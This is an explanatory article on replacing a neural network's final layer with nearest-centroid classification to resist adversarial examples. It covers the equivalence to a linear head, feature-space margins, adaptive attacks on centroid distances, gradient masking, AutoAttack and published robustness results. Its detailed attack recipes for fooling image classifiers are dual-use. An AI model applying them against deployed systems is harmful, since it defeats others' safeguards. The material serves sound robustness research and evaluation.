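# Nearest-centroid classification as a defence against adversarial examples: robustness, accuracy cost and adaptive attacks

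## What is a nearest-centroid classifier, and how could it serve as a defence?

A nearest-centroid classifier gives an input the label of the class whose average example is closest to it. In a neural network, this rule replaces the final layer. The rest of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the classifier compares that list with the average list for each class. Some researchers have proposed this replacement as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them.

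### Adversarial examples and how researchers measure robustness

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the effect with a picture of a panda. To a person, the altered copy looks identical to the original, but the network no longer labels it "Panda".

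The perturbation budget is the largest change that an attacker may make. It is often stated in the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. *DeepFool* (2015) sets no budget and defines a classifier's robustness at an image as the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted label.

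Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a named attack and budget. The attack must be named because when one attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed. *RobustBench* (2020) therefore treats accuracy under an attack as an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the network's error changes with each pixel value, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the error, brings the image back inside the budget if necessary, and repeats. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) ran 50 such steps at 8/255 against an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy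 was 92.9% and robust accuracy was 3.6%. In the same experiments, adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, raised robust accuracy to 47.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 83.7% and took much more computation. A defence that only replaced the final layer would need far less computation than adversarial training.

A white-box attacker has full access to the network and can compute its gradients exactly. A black-box attacker can only query it, or attack a substitute network and rely on the kind of transfer that Szegedy and colleagues observed. Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2020) explain in *Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers* how an attacker can estimate gradients from queries. The attacker changes the image slightly in one direction, then in the opposite direction, and uses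 the difference between the two outputs to estimate the slope.

Black-box attacks also help to expose gradient masking, in which a defence makes the network's gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. A test with PGD then overstates the defence's robustness. A sound test needs an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at the rule the defence actually uses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for people who test defences, tells them to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Many papers also report results under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists these as two versions of PGD with different loss functions, an attack that looks for a nearby decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses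 no gradients. Because AutoAttack is general-purpose, running it is not the same as designing an attack for a particular defence.

### The procedure

Turning a trained network into a nearest-centroid classifier takes four steps, and none of them alters the network's weights.

1. Choose a layer, commonly the last one before the class scores. Everything up to that layer is the feature extractor, which turns an input x into a feature vector z.
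2. Pass the training images through the extractor and average the feature vectors class by class. The average for class i is its centroid, μ_i.
3. Pass the new input through the same extractor to get its z.
4. Compute the distance ‖z − μ_i‖ to every centroid and output the class with the smallest.

Gragnaniello and colleagues describe this procedure as a defence for a CIFAR-10 network, using ten centroids. They call it the "nearest neighbor" defence, which is slightly misleading because it compares inputs with class averages rather than individual training images. They judge it "somewhat inferior" to the standard classifier but more robust to attack. It also suits systems such as face recognition, where new people keep enrolling, because the operator can add a person by storing reference features without retraining the network.

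The mean is a natural summary of a class when the distance is Euclidean, because it is the single point with the smallest total squared distance to the examples it represents. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) notes this property and uses the nearest-centroid rule to recognise new classes from a handful of examples.

The choice of layer involves a trade-off. A network separates the classes better in its later layers, which favours a late layer for classifying clean images. But *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) compared shallow and deep layers and found that the features of attacked images also drift further from their correct class with depth. In the deep layers, they lay inside the wrong classes.

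A class's reference point can be fixed in advance or learned, instead of being averaged from data. Pang and colleagues use preset centres. Before training, they compute one point per class, all at the same distance from the origin and with the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. They then train the network to bring each class's features to its own point. Other methods use prototypes, which are reference points learned as free parameters along with the rest of the network, and a class may have several. (Snell and colleagues also call their class means prototypes, but each one is an average of labelled examples, so it is a centroid.) Computing centroids for a finished network leaves the feature extractor unchanged, whereas training with preset centres or prototypes changes it, so any gain in robustness may come entirely from the new features rather than the distance rule.

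### Why the rule is still a linear head

The usual final layer of a network is a linear head. It scores class i by w_i·z + b_i, where w_i is a learned weight vector and b_i a learned number, the bias, and it outputs the class with the highest score. Measuring distances looks like a different operation. With one centroid per class it is the same one, and a line of algebra is enough to see it:

‖z − μ_i‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z·μ_i + ‖μ_i‖²

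The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class wins. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 turns the smallest distance into the largest score:

score of class i = z·μ_i − ‖μ_i‖²/2

This is a linear head with weights w_i = μ_i and bias b_i = −‖μ_i‖²/2. Snell and colleagues give the same result with every score doubled, which does not change any decision. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that the rule is linear in the network's features, not in the input, so all the curvature of the full classifier comes from the extractor.

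The replacement therefore keeps the same kind of decision boundary but changes how the weights are set. Ordinary training adjusts every w_i and b_i freely to reduce the error, while the centroid rule ties each w_i to a class mean, which then determines b_i.

Conversely, Pang and colleagues rewrite any linear head as a comparison of distances to the points w_i/2, with an offset of b_i + ‖w_i‖²/4 in favour of each class. If the offsets are equal, the linear head is already a nearest-point rule. If they differ, adding one fixed vector v to every w_i can often make them equal. This adds the same amount, v·z, to every score, so it doesn't change any decisions. Some choice of v will usually equalise the offsets if the network has at least as many features as classes. Most linear heads of that size are therefore equivalent to nearest-point rules, but their points are not the class means.

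The equivalence does not hold for some variants. If a class has several prototypes, its score is the highest of several linear scores, and its boundary can bend. If each class measures distance on its own scale, the quadratic terms no longer cancel and the boundaries curve. Using the distance instead of its square does not change any label, because the order of the distances stays the same, but the scores are no longer linear in z. This can affect an attack that follows the gradients of the scores.

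A well-trained network may come close to the centroid rule without any intervention. Papyan and colleagues, as summarised by Alqithami (2026) in *CÆNL*, found that late in training the features of each class contract towards their mean, the weights of the linear head align with the class means, and the network's decisions approach those of a nearest-centroid classifier. They named this neural collapse. To the extent that a network reaches this state, replacing its head with centroids should change very little, on both clean and altered inputs.

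### When distance and cosine similarity agree

Many classifiers compare the directions of vectors and ignore their lengths. Cosine similarity does this by dividing the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, which leaves only the cosine of the angle between them. If all the centroids have the same length, the bias −‖μ_i‖²/2 is the same for every class, so the nearest-centroid rule picks the class with the largest z·μ_i, which is also the class with the largest cosine similarity. Scaling z up or down does not change the choice. The preset centres of Pang and colleagues have equal lengths by design, so choosing the nearest centre always gives the same class as choosing the one with the largest cosine similarity.

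Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can choose different classes when the centroids have unequal lengths. For example, if the centroids are at (1, 0) and (4, 4), a feature vector at (1, 1) is at distance 1 from the first and about 4.2 from the second, so the Euclidean rule chooses the first. Cosine similarity chooses the second because (1, 1) points in exactly the same direction as (4, 4).

The difference affects how to read published comparisons. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, observes that one of the most accurate recent "nearest centroids" networks uses cosine similarity between normalised vectors, which makes it equivalent in form to an ordinary linear head. We can therefore learn little about Euclidean distances from its results. Snell and colleagues found Euclidean distance substantially more accurate than cosine on clean images in few-shot tasks.

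### The margin in feature space

Because the rule is linear in z, the boundary between two classes y and j is flat. It consists of the points equally far from μ_y and μ_j, which form the plane that cuts the line between the two centroids in half at a right angle. The feature-space margin of z is its distance from that plane:

margin = (‖z − μ_j‖² − ‖z − μ_y‖²) / (2‖μ_j − μ_y‖)

The formula comes from subtracting the score of class j from the score of class y. The difference is half the gap between the squared distances, and it grows by ‖μ_y − μ_j‖ per unit of movement in the direction from μ_j to μ_y. Dividing the difference by this rate gives the margin as a length, which is positive if z lies on the side of class y and negative if it lies on the side of class j. With more than two classes, the smallest margin over all rivals j is the length of the shortest move in feature space that changes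 the label.

Suppose the centroid μ_y of class y is at (0, 0), the centroid μ_j of class j is at (4, 0), and the feature vector z is at (1, 1). The squared distance from z to μ_j is 9 + 1 = 10, and to μ_y it is 1 + 1 = 2, so the margin is (10 − 2) / (2 × 4) = 1. This is the distance from z to the boundary, the vertical line where the first coordinate equals 2. The second coordinate has no effect, since moving z up or down changes both squared distances by the same amount. A feature vector exactly on its own centroid would have a margin of 2, half the distance between the centroids.

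### The hope, and the gap in it

The rule is accurate on ordinary inputs when the classes form tight clusters that lie far apart. Alqithami proves that, if the classes are equally likely, the error rate is at most 4W/d², where W is the average squared distance of a feature vector from its own class mean and d is the distance between the two closest means. A vector nearer than d/2 to its own mean cannot be nearer to another, so errors occur only for vectors at least d/2 from their own mean, and a small W makes such vectors rare. With W = 0.5 and d = 4, the rule errs on at most 12.5% of inputs.

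The defence relies on the attacker having to move z across the gap between clusters. *3D-ANC* (2025), a version for three-dimensional point clouds, argues that perturbations "struggle to shift samples across well-separated decision boundaries". It reports that accuracy under attack correlates with how cleanly the classes separate, though this does not establish that the separation causes the robustness. The gap was wide in the CIFAR-10 network of Gragnaniello and colleagues, where features lay on average 0.2 from their own centroid and 0.81 from the centroid of the most distant class, which was the attacker's target. For an image at those distances, the margin formula puts the boundary with the target class between 0.3 and 0.5 away, depending on the distance between the two centroids, which is further than the typical spread of a class.

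However, the budget limits the change in pixels, while the margin is a distance in feature space, and nothing in the centroid rule connects the two. A small change in the input may move z a long way. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues designed to do this. It searches within a small ℓ∞ budget for a version of a source image whose internal features resemble those of a target image from another class. When the researchers converted the resulting features back into pictures, they looked like the target. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured distances on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that many adversarial images had features far from those of real images in their original class. The great majority had moved close to the class the attacker wanted.

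Inspecting the clusters cannot rule out such jumps. Alqithami shows this with a family of small networks. There are four inputs, each with two pixel values between 0 and 1. The two inputs in class 1 have a first value of 1/4, and the two in class 2 have a first value of 3/4. Every network in the family maps them to the same four feature vectors, which form two clusters with centroids near (0.98, 0) and (−0.98, 0). Each vector lies 0.2 from its centroid and has a margin of 0.98. The networks differ only in a narrow spike that the extractor adds right beside each input. Because of the spike, raising the first pixel value by a tiny amount η moves z across the boundary for all four inputs. Making the spikes narrower allows η to be arbitrarily small without changing the clean features. Without the spikes, the nearest boundary would be 1/4 away in input space.

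The construction is artificial, and Alqithami acknowledges that it does not identify what goes wrong inside trained networks. But the paper's trained networks, including some trained with a penalty that favours compact classes, had near-zero accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They used an ordinary linear head, so the result is evidence against relying on compact classes for robustness, but it does not directly test nearest-centroid classification.

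A nearest-centroid defence also needs a limit on how far the features can move for a given change in the input. A Lipschitz constant L provides this limit. If the features never move more than L times as far as the input, a margin of m in feature space keeps the label the same for every input change smaller than m/L. Computing centroids by averaging a trained network's features does not lower L.

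## How is an attack aimed at the distance to a centroid?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works against a nearest-centroid classifier much as it does against any other network. The attacker only has to change the loss, which they try to increase, so that it reflects the distances that determine the label. With an unsuitable loss, PGD can fail on almost every image even though adversarial examples exist well inside the perturbation budget.

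### PGD step by step

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen published defences and lowered the claimed accuracy of every one. Most of their attacks are versions of PGD. For an image x with true class y and an ℓ∞ budget ε, the full procedure is:

1. Pick a random starting image within ε of x.
2. Compute the loss at the current image and its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
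3. Move each pixel value by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Clip any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically between 50 and 1,000 times.

Step 3 uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient. With a budget of 8/255 and the step of 2/255 that Pang and colleagues used, four steps in the same direction take a pixel from its original value to the limit. The remaining steps improve the combination of pixel changes.

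To compute the gradient, the attacker works backwards through the network using the chain rule:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇_z L

Here J is the table of derivatives of each feature with respect to each pixel value. The gradient of the loss, ∇_z L, gives the direction in which the attacker wants to move the feature vector z. J depends only on the extractor, so replacing a linear head with centroids changes only ∇_z L. Squared distances to fixed centroids are smooth functions of z, so the attacker can differentiate them exactly.

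An attacker who targets the original head tries to move z along w_j − w_y, the difference between two learned weight vectors. To cross the boundary of the centroid rule, z has to move along μ_j − μ_y. If the two directions differ, an image that fools the original head may still lie on the correct side of the centroid boundary. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker was targeting a different boundary.

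### Four losses

Let j be a wrong class. An attacker who knows the centroids could use any of these losses:

| Loss | What the attack does | Direction of a step in feature space |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | raises −log p_y, with probabilities computed from the scores −‖z − μ_i‖² | 2 Σ p_j(μ_j − μ_y), summed over the wrong classes |
| Pushing away | raises ‖z − μ_y‖² | 2(z − μ_y) |
| Pulling towards a target | lowers ‖z − μ_j‖² | 2(μ_j − z) |
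| Difference of squared distances | raises ‖z − μ_y‖² − ‖z − μ_j‖² | 2(μ_j − μ_y) |

The two-centroid example from the previous section brings out the differences. The true centroid is at (0, 0), the rival's is at (4, 0), and the boundary is where the first coordinate equals 2. Suppose that the pixel budget lets the attacker reach any of the following points:

| Feature vector | Distance to own centroid | Distance to rival | Difference of squares | Label |
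|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the start | 1.41 | 3.16 | −8 | correct |
| (1, 5) | 5.10 | 5.83 | −8 | correct |
| (1.9, 0) | 1.90 | 2.10 | −0.8 | correct |
| (2.1, 3) | 3.66 | 3.55 | +0.8 | wrong |

Maximising the distance from z to its own centroid moves z to (1, 5). The distance more than triples, from 1.41 to 5.10, but z moves parallel to the boundary, so the label stays correct. This can happen when small pixel changes move the second feature a long way and the first hardly at all. A better search would not help, because the point that maximises the loss is still classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, and they found this defect in many of the evaluations they re-examined.

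Pushing z away from its own centroid also works poorly at first when the clusters are tight. The gradient is zero if z lies exactly on the centroid, and training with preset centres brings features close to it. A random start gives the attack a nonzero gradient, but the attack then pushes z further in whatever direction the random start moved it. Pang and colleagues used this loss for the untargeted tests of their preset centres, in which any wrong label counts as a success. For targeted tests, which require a particular wrong label, they pulled z towards the target's centre.

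Pulling z towards a target centroid μ_j is safer, because the label must be j once z is closer to μ_j than half the distance from μ_j to the nearest other centroid. In the example, any point less than 2 from the rival's centroid is enough. If the budget is too small to bring z that close, this loss can also fail. It is lower at (1.9, 0), which is 2.10 from the rival, than at (2.1, 3), which is 3.55 away, although only the second point has the wrong label. The attack has used part of its budget to reduce the second coordinate, which has no effect on the label.

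The difference of squared distances avoids both problems. It is positive exactly when z is closer to the rival than to its own centroid, and it equals the feature-space margin multiplied by −2‖μ_j − μ_y‖. It does not change when z moves parallel to the boundary, as the first two rows of the table show. Its gradient in feature space is constant, so it does not shrink as z approaches a centroid. The gradient in pixel space still varies because J changes from one image to the next, so PGD can still get stuck.

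Squaring the distances matters because the gradient can otherwise be zero. The difference of the plain distances has the same sign as the squared version, but its gradient is the difference between two unit vectors, which point from the two centroids to z. When z is at (−1, 0), its own centroid lies directly between it and the rival centroid, so the unit vectors are identical and the gradient is zero. The squared version has a gradient of (8, 0) at the same point.

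### How cross-entropy can stall

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for PGD. To apply it to a centroid classifier, the attacker turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the gradient of this loss points in the same direction as the gradient of the difference of squared distances, but is scaled by the rival class's probability p_j. PGD discards the size of the gradient, so the two losses should produce the same attack in this case.

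They stop doing so when p_j becomes too small for the computer to represent. If the true class scores 200 higher than the rival, p_j is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so p_j rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero for every pixel, so PGD never leaves its random starting point. A gap of a little over 100 is enough.

Tramèr and colleagues found such gaps in the network that Pang and colleagues had trained with preset centres, where the largest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. The distances between centres explain the size of these scores. Ten centres of length 10, spread as widely as possible around the origin, are about 14.9 apart, so the squared distance between any two is about 222. A feature vector close to its own centre therefore has one score near 0 and nine near −222.

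A large gap in scores is not evidence of robustness, because multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the gap without changing any label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel. PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant. The network kept 79.67% accuracy under their cross-entropy attack but only 41.16% under an attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores.

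Saturation can weaken an attack before the gradient reaches zero if the attack code omits the sign in step 3. Tramèr and colleagues found this error in the evaluation of a method for detecting adversarial examples. The size of the cross-entropy gradient varied from 1 on images the model classified with low confidence to 10⁻⁵ or less on those it classified with high confidence, so the attack barely changed the high-confidence images. It succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with more than 32% with a loss based on the difference between two scores.

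With more than two classes, dividing the scores by a constant may not be enough. The cross-entropy step points towards a weighted average of the wrong centroids. If z lies on one of ten evenly spread preset centroids, the other nine have equal weight, so the step points towards the origin, where all ten classes tie. The origin is 10 away, while the boundary with any one other centroid is only about 7.5 away. Cross-entropy is also higher near the origin (ln 10, or 2.30) than just across the boundary halfway to another centroid (about 0.69), even though a point slightly short of the origin is still classified correctly.

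This geometry may help explain Tramèr and colleagues' results. Dividing the scores by a constant made their attack on the preset centres only somewhat stronger, whereas pulling z towards each centre in turn cut accuracy to below 0.5%.

### One run for each wrong class

A multi-targeted attack runs PGD once for each wrong class, which is nine times per image on CIFAR-10, and succeeds if any run does. Each run targets a single centroid, so z does not drift towards an average of the wrong centroids or switch from one to another partway through.

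The attacker has to run the attack against every class to find which one takes the smallest pixel changes to reach. Trying only the class with the smallest feature-space margin would save time and is a reasonable first guess, but that margin doesn't account for how the extractor maps pixels to features. A boundary that is further away in feature space may take smaller pixel changes to reach.

Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of the same attack on 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of them. The largest difference was for a network with a robust accuracy of 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the untargeted version was usually stronger.

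Restarts repeat the whole search from different random starting points. An attack that gets stuck from one start may succeed from another, and Tramèr and colleagues report that repeated attempts can lower measured accuracy by 10% or more. Checking every image the search passes through also helps, since PGD may cross a boundary and later return.

They used all of these measures against a defence that closely resembles the centroid rule. The defence trains several networks to output a binary code and chooses the class with the closest codeword. Its published accuracy was 57% at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). They reduced this to below 20% by removing a numerically unstable step and using a loss based on score differences. They then reduced it to below 5% by targeting all nine wrong classes, restarting the attack five times and counting a success at any step.

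### Checking that a failed attack means something

If PGD fails, the network may be robust or the search may have stopped too early. The simplest check is to add steps until the result stops changing, because accuracy may still be falling after 10 or 20 steps. Tramèr and colleagues applied this check to a set of adversarially trained detectors. Increasing their best attack to 200 steps and 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, which gave them some confidence in the result.

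Several patterns suggest gradient masking:

- **Accuracy stays high at very large budgets.** The codeword defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot really exceed 10%.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** One defence uses an activation function with deliberate jumps to spoil the gradients. In Croce and Hein's tests it kept 39.99% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack with full access, but 20.44% under the black-box Square Attack.
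- **A cruder attack beats a more thorough one.** A single gradient step should not find adversarial examples that repeated steps miss.
- **Rescaling the scores changes the measured accuracy.** The labels are the same before and after, so the difference must come from the attack.

Gradient masking can also come from the extractor, and a better loss at the centroids will not remove it then. To attack the activation function with jumps, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step, which revealed the overall slope behind the jumps. Accuracy fell from the published 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained version, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

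### Matching the features of a real image

Instead of aiming for a centroid, an attacker can aim for the features of a particular image, as Sabour and colleagues (2016) did in the attack described earlier. With PGD, the attacker minimises

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where x′ is the altered image and x_t is a clean image from another class. If the match is perfect, anything that the classifier computes from the features is the same for x′ as for x_t. This includes the nearest centroid, the distance to it and the result of any further check based on the features.

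The method is therefore useful against defences that combine a classifier with a detector. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the class scores change. They altered each image to match the scores of a clean image from another class. The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them. When the attack also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none. Another defence applied a complicated probabilistic classifier to the features of a standard network. Matching those features succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

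An attacker does not need a full match to fool a plain centroid rule. Like pulling towards a centroid, matching uses part of the attack's budget on features that do not affect the label. It also depends on the extractor's features being easy to move. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarially trained networks made this kind of matching difficult, so a failed match is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

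The attacker can also target an earlier layer. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) trained a small classifier on the features of an intermediate layer, then used PGD to raise that classifier's loss without using the network's own output. In an ordinarily trained network, the disturbance grew as it passed through the later layers and made the final label wrong. They also attacked earlier layers in seven defended networks that had reported high accuracy under PGD, and found that this could reduce their accuracy too. An attacker could adapt this method to a centroid defence by computing a second set of centroids at an earlier layer and crossing the boundary there first. This is most likely to help when the layers just before the final features have poor gradients.

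### Estimating the gradient from queries

A black-box attacker cannot compute J, but the paired queries that Gragnaniello and colleagues use to estimate gradients also work for a distance. Let D(x) be the distance from the features of x to the target centroid, φ a direction of change in the image with length 1, and h a small number. Then

slope of D along φ ≈ [D(x + hφ) − D(x − hφ)] / 2h

If the distance is 0.79 on one side and 0.81 on the other, the attacker moves the image towards the first. Repeating this with each pixel value as φ gives the whole gradient, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at two queries each, one gradient takes 6,144 queries. A pixel-by-pixel attack on a centroid classifier took an average of 71,420 queries for each image it fooled. Faster methods change many pixels at once. One by Gragnaniello and colleagues changes 20 at a time, where the change is least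 visible.

To compute D, the attacker needs the features and an estimate of the centroid. Some face-recognition systems return the features directly. In a contest that Gragnaniello and colleagues entered, each attacker received five pictures of the target person and had to bring a picture of someone else close, in its features, to the centroid of the five pictures' features. If the system returns a score for every class, the attacker can apply the same formula to the difference between two scores. Saturated probabilities are less useful, because both queries may return exactly 1 for the true class and give an estimated slope of zero.

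A weak black-box attack can make a defence look more robust than it is, just as a weak white-box attack can. Pang and colleagues tested their preset centres with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from random changes to the whole image. Accuracy was 57% with 128 samples per estimate and 37% with 8,192. Rounding is another source of error. Gragnaniello and colleagues tested a different query-based attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and it succeeded 8.74% of the time when the system rounded pixel values to whole levels. The same attack always succeeded without rounding and without a limit on visible distortion.

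### What AutoAttack assumes about the scores

AutoAttack removes many of the choices that can make a PGD test unreliable. Its version of PGD, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget. At set points during the run, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image found so far.

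One of its two PGD attacks uses cross-entropy and can stall on saturated scores. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to avoid this problem. Write s_i for the score of class i, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores. The basic form is

DLR = −(s_y − highest wrong score) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎)

The loss is positive only when the predicted label is wrong. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive constant does not change it. AutoAttack uses a targeted form, with the target's score in the numerator and a slightly different denominator, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

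This suits the centroid rule well if the scores are negative squared distances. The numerator is then the difference between the squared distances to the true centroid and to the nearest wrong one. The equivalent linear scores give exactly the same loss.

The person running the test must still supply the right scores. If the code passes AutoAttack the scores of the original linear head, AutoAttack will attack the wrong classifier. If it passes saturated probabilities, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, the ratio stays at −1 and its gradient disappears. The formula also needs at least three classes, or four in the targeted form.

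AutoAttack's boundary-seeking attack and Square Attack offer some protection against such failures. Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help, using at most 5,000 queries. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, 35.82% under Square Attack and 0.00% under the targeted DLR attack. Across all the deterministic networks they tested, accuracy under the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 percentage points higher than under the best single attack, while accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points higher.

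The targeted attack is slow because it repeats the search for each class. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) proposes a faster version that starts the search with cross-entropy and uses the untargeted DLR loss for the main part. A refined version adds a few early steps that move the image away from the class ranked tenth. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 67.44% under the refined attack, which took 275 seconds, and 67.29% under the targeted attack, which took 1,938 seconds, about seven times as long.

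The saving would be useful for large tests, but Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested networks trained for robustness, not centroid classifiers. With a score gap of 200, the initial cross-entropy gradient would be zero, so the attack would lose the benefit of its new start. The DLR steps that follow could still work.

### What an adequate test includes

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. For a nearest-centroid classifier, an adequate test should do the following:

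1. Attack the complete classifier, from the pixels through the extractor to the same centroids that decide the label.
2. Run PGD on the difference of squared distances, once for each wrong class and from several random starts. An image counts as robust only if every run fails.
3. Run AutoAttack as well, with negative squared distances as the scores.
4. Increase the number of steps until accuracy settles, and increase the budget until it falls to the level of guessing or below.
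5. Include an attack that uses no gradients, with enough queries for its result to settle too.
6. Add any extra part of the defence, such as a detector, to the attack's objective, and try feature matching against the combination.
7. Attack the same extractor with its original linear head, using equal effort and a loss suited to that head, to separate the effect of the rule from that of the extractor.

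## How much harder is a network to fool when centroids replace its final layer?

In the most direct test of the centroid rule, a white-box attack succeeded on 92% of images, compared with 99% for the same network with its linear head. That drop may exaggerate the effect, because success was defined differently in the two cases. The gains were much larger in other experiments, but most used attacks aimed at a different classifier, and one used only a single attack, which may have stalled.

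### How the PQP attack works

Gragnaniello and colleagues ran this test on ResNet32, a 32-layer network, with CIFAR-10 images. They used four existing attacks and a black-box attack of their own, called perceptual quality-preserving (PQP). PQP tries to keep its changes hard to see. It measures visibility with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. The attack works as follows:

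1. Calculate how much a change to each pixel would affect the SSIM, and keep the 66% of pixels with the smallest effect. This takes no queries, because the SSIM depends only on the images.
2. Pick 20 of these pixels at random and raise or lower each by one level out of 255.
3. Query the network with this change added to the image, then with the same change subtracted.
4. Keep the version that brings the output closer to the target. If neither does, try another random change. After 20 failed attempts, accept a change anyway, so that the search does not get stuck.
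5. Repeat until the attack succeeds or the SSIM falls below 0.95, which counts as a failure.

The pixels that PQP keeps lie mostly along edges and in textured areas, where people are less likely to notice errors. Changing these pixels is also effective because a network relies heavily on these areas to choose a label.

The white-box attack was I-FGSM, which is essentially PGD without the random start. The other black-box attacks were IFD, IGE-QR-RG and NAttack. IFD estimates the gradient one pixel at a time, IGE-QR-RG estimates it for random groups of pixels, and NAttack searches for a distribution of changes likely to fool the network. All five attacks had to stay within the SSIM limit and use whole pixel levels.

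Each attack aimed for the hardest target class. With the linear head, this was the class in which the network had the lowest confidence, and the attack succeeded once that confidence exceeded 0.9. With centroids, it was the class whose centroid was farthest from the image's features. The attack reduced the Euclidean distance to that centroid, so it tested the centroid rule directly. To succeed, the attack had to bring the features within 0.2 of the target centroid and closer to it than to any other.

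### Results with and without centroids

| Attack | Success, linear head | Success, centroids | Average queries, linear head | Average queries, centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (white-box) | 98.69% | 92.03% | 9 | 23 |
| IFD | 99.01% | 92.37% | 26,639 | 71,420 |
| IGE-QR-RG | 95.84% | 81.37% | 5,467 | 11,278 |
| NAttack | 92.97% | 84.00% | 11,459 | 38,419 |
| PQP | 98.61% | 95.81% | 1,593 | 3,991 |

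Every attack succeeded less often against the centroids, with drops ranging from 2.8 percentage points for PQP to 14.5 for IGE-QR-RG. The defence therefore appears about five times as effective when tested only with IGE-QR-RG as when tested only with PQP. Security depends on the best attack, which still reached the hardest target for almost 96% of images.

The attacks also needed more queries, about 2.5 times as many for PQP and more than three times as many for NAttack. These averages exclude the queries spent on failed attacks. If a system limits queries or charges for them, the extra queries could matter more than the small drop in attack success.

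The white-box attack also had to make larger changes against the centroids. Its reported signal-to-noise ratios correspond to a typical change of about 1.9 levels per colour value with the linear head and 3.6 with the centroids. Both changes are small, but the difference is some evidence that the centroid targets were harder to reach.

PQP did better than I-FGSM, the white-box attack, against the centroids. I-FGSM follows the gradient without accounting for SSIM, so it can reach the limit on visible change before it reaches the target. PQP selects pixels to avoid reaching that limit. Such a result is often a sign of gradient masking, but the attacks' different handling of SSIM is a simpler explanation here.

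### Why the drop does not isolate the classifier

The researchers used a different definition of success for each classifier, and both required more than a changed label. An attack on the linear head had to reach a confidence above 0.9, which requires the target's score to be at least 2.2 higher than every other score. With the centroids, the attack had to bring the features within 0.2 of the target, well beyond the point where the label changes.

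On average, an image's features start 0.81 from the target centroid and 0.2 from their own. They have to move at least 0.61 for the attack to succeed, but the decision boundary is only 0.3 to 0.5 away, so the attack had to move them roughly 1.2 to 2 times as far as the boundary. Some of the failures may be images that already had the wrong label when the SSIM limit stopped the attack.

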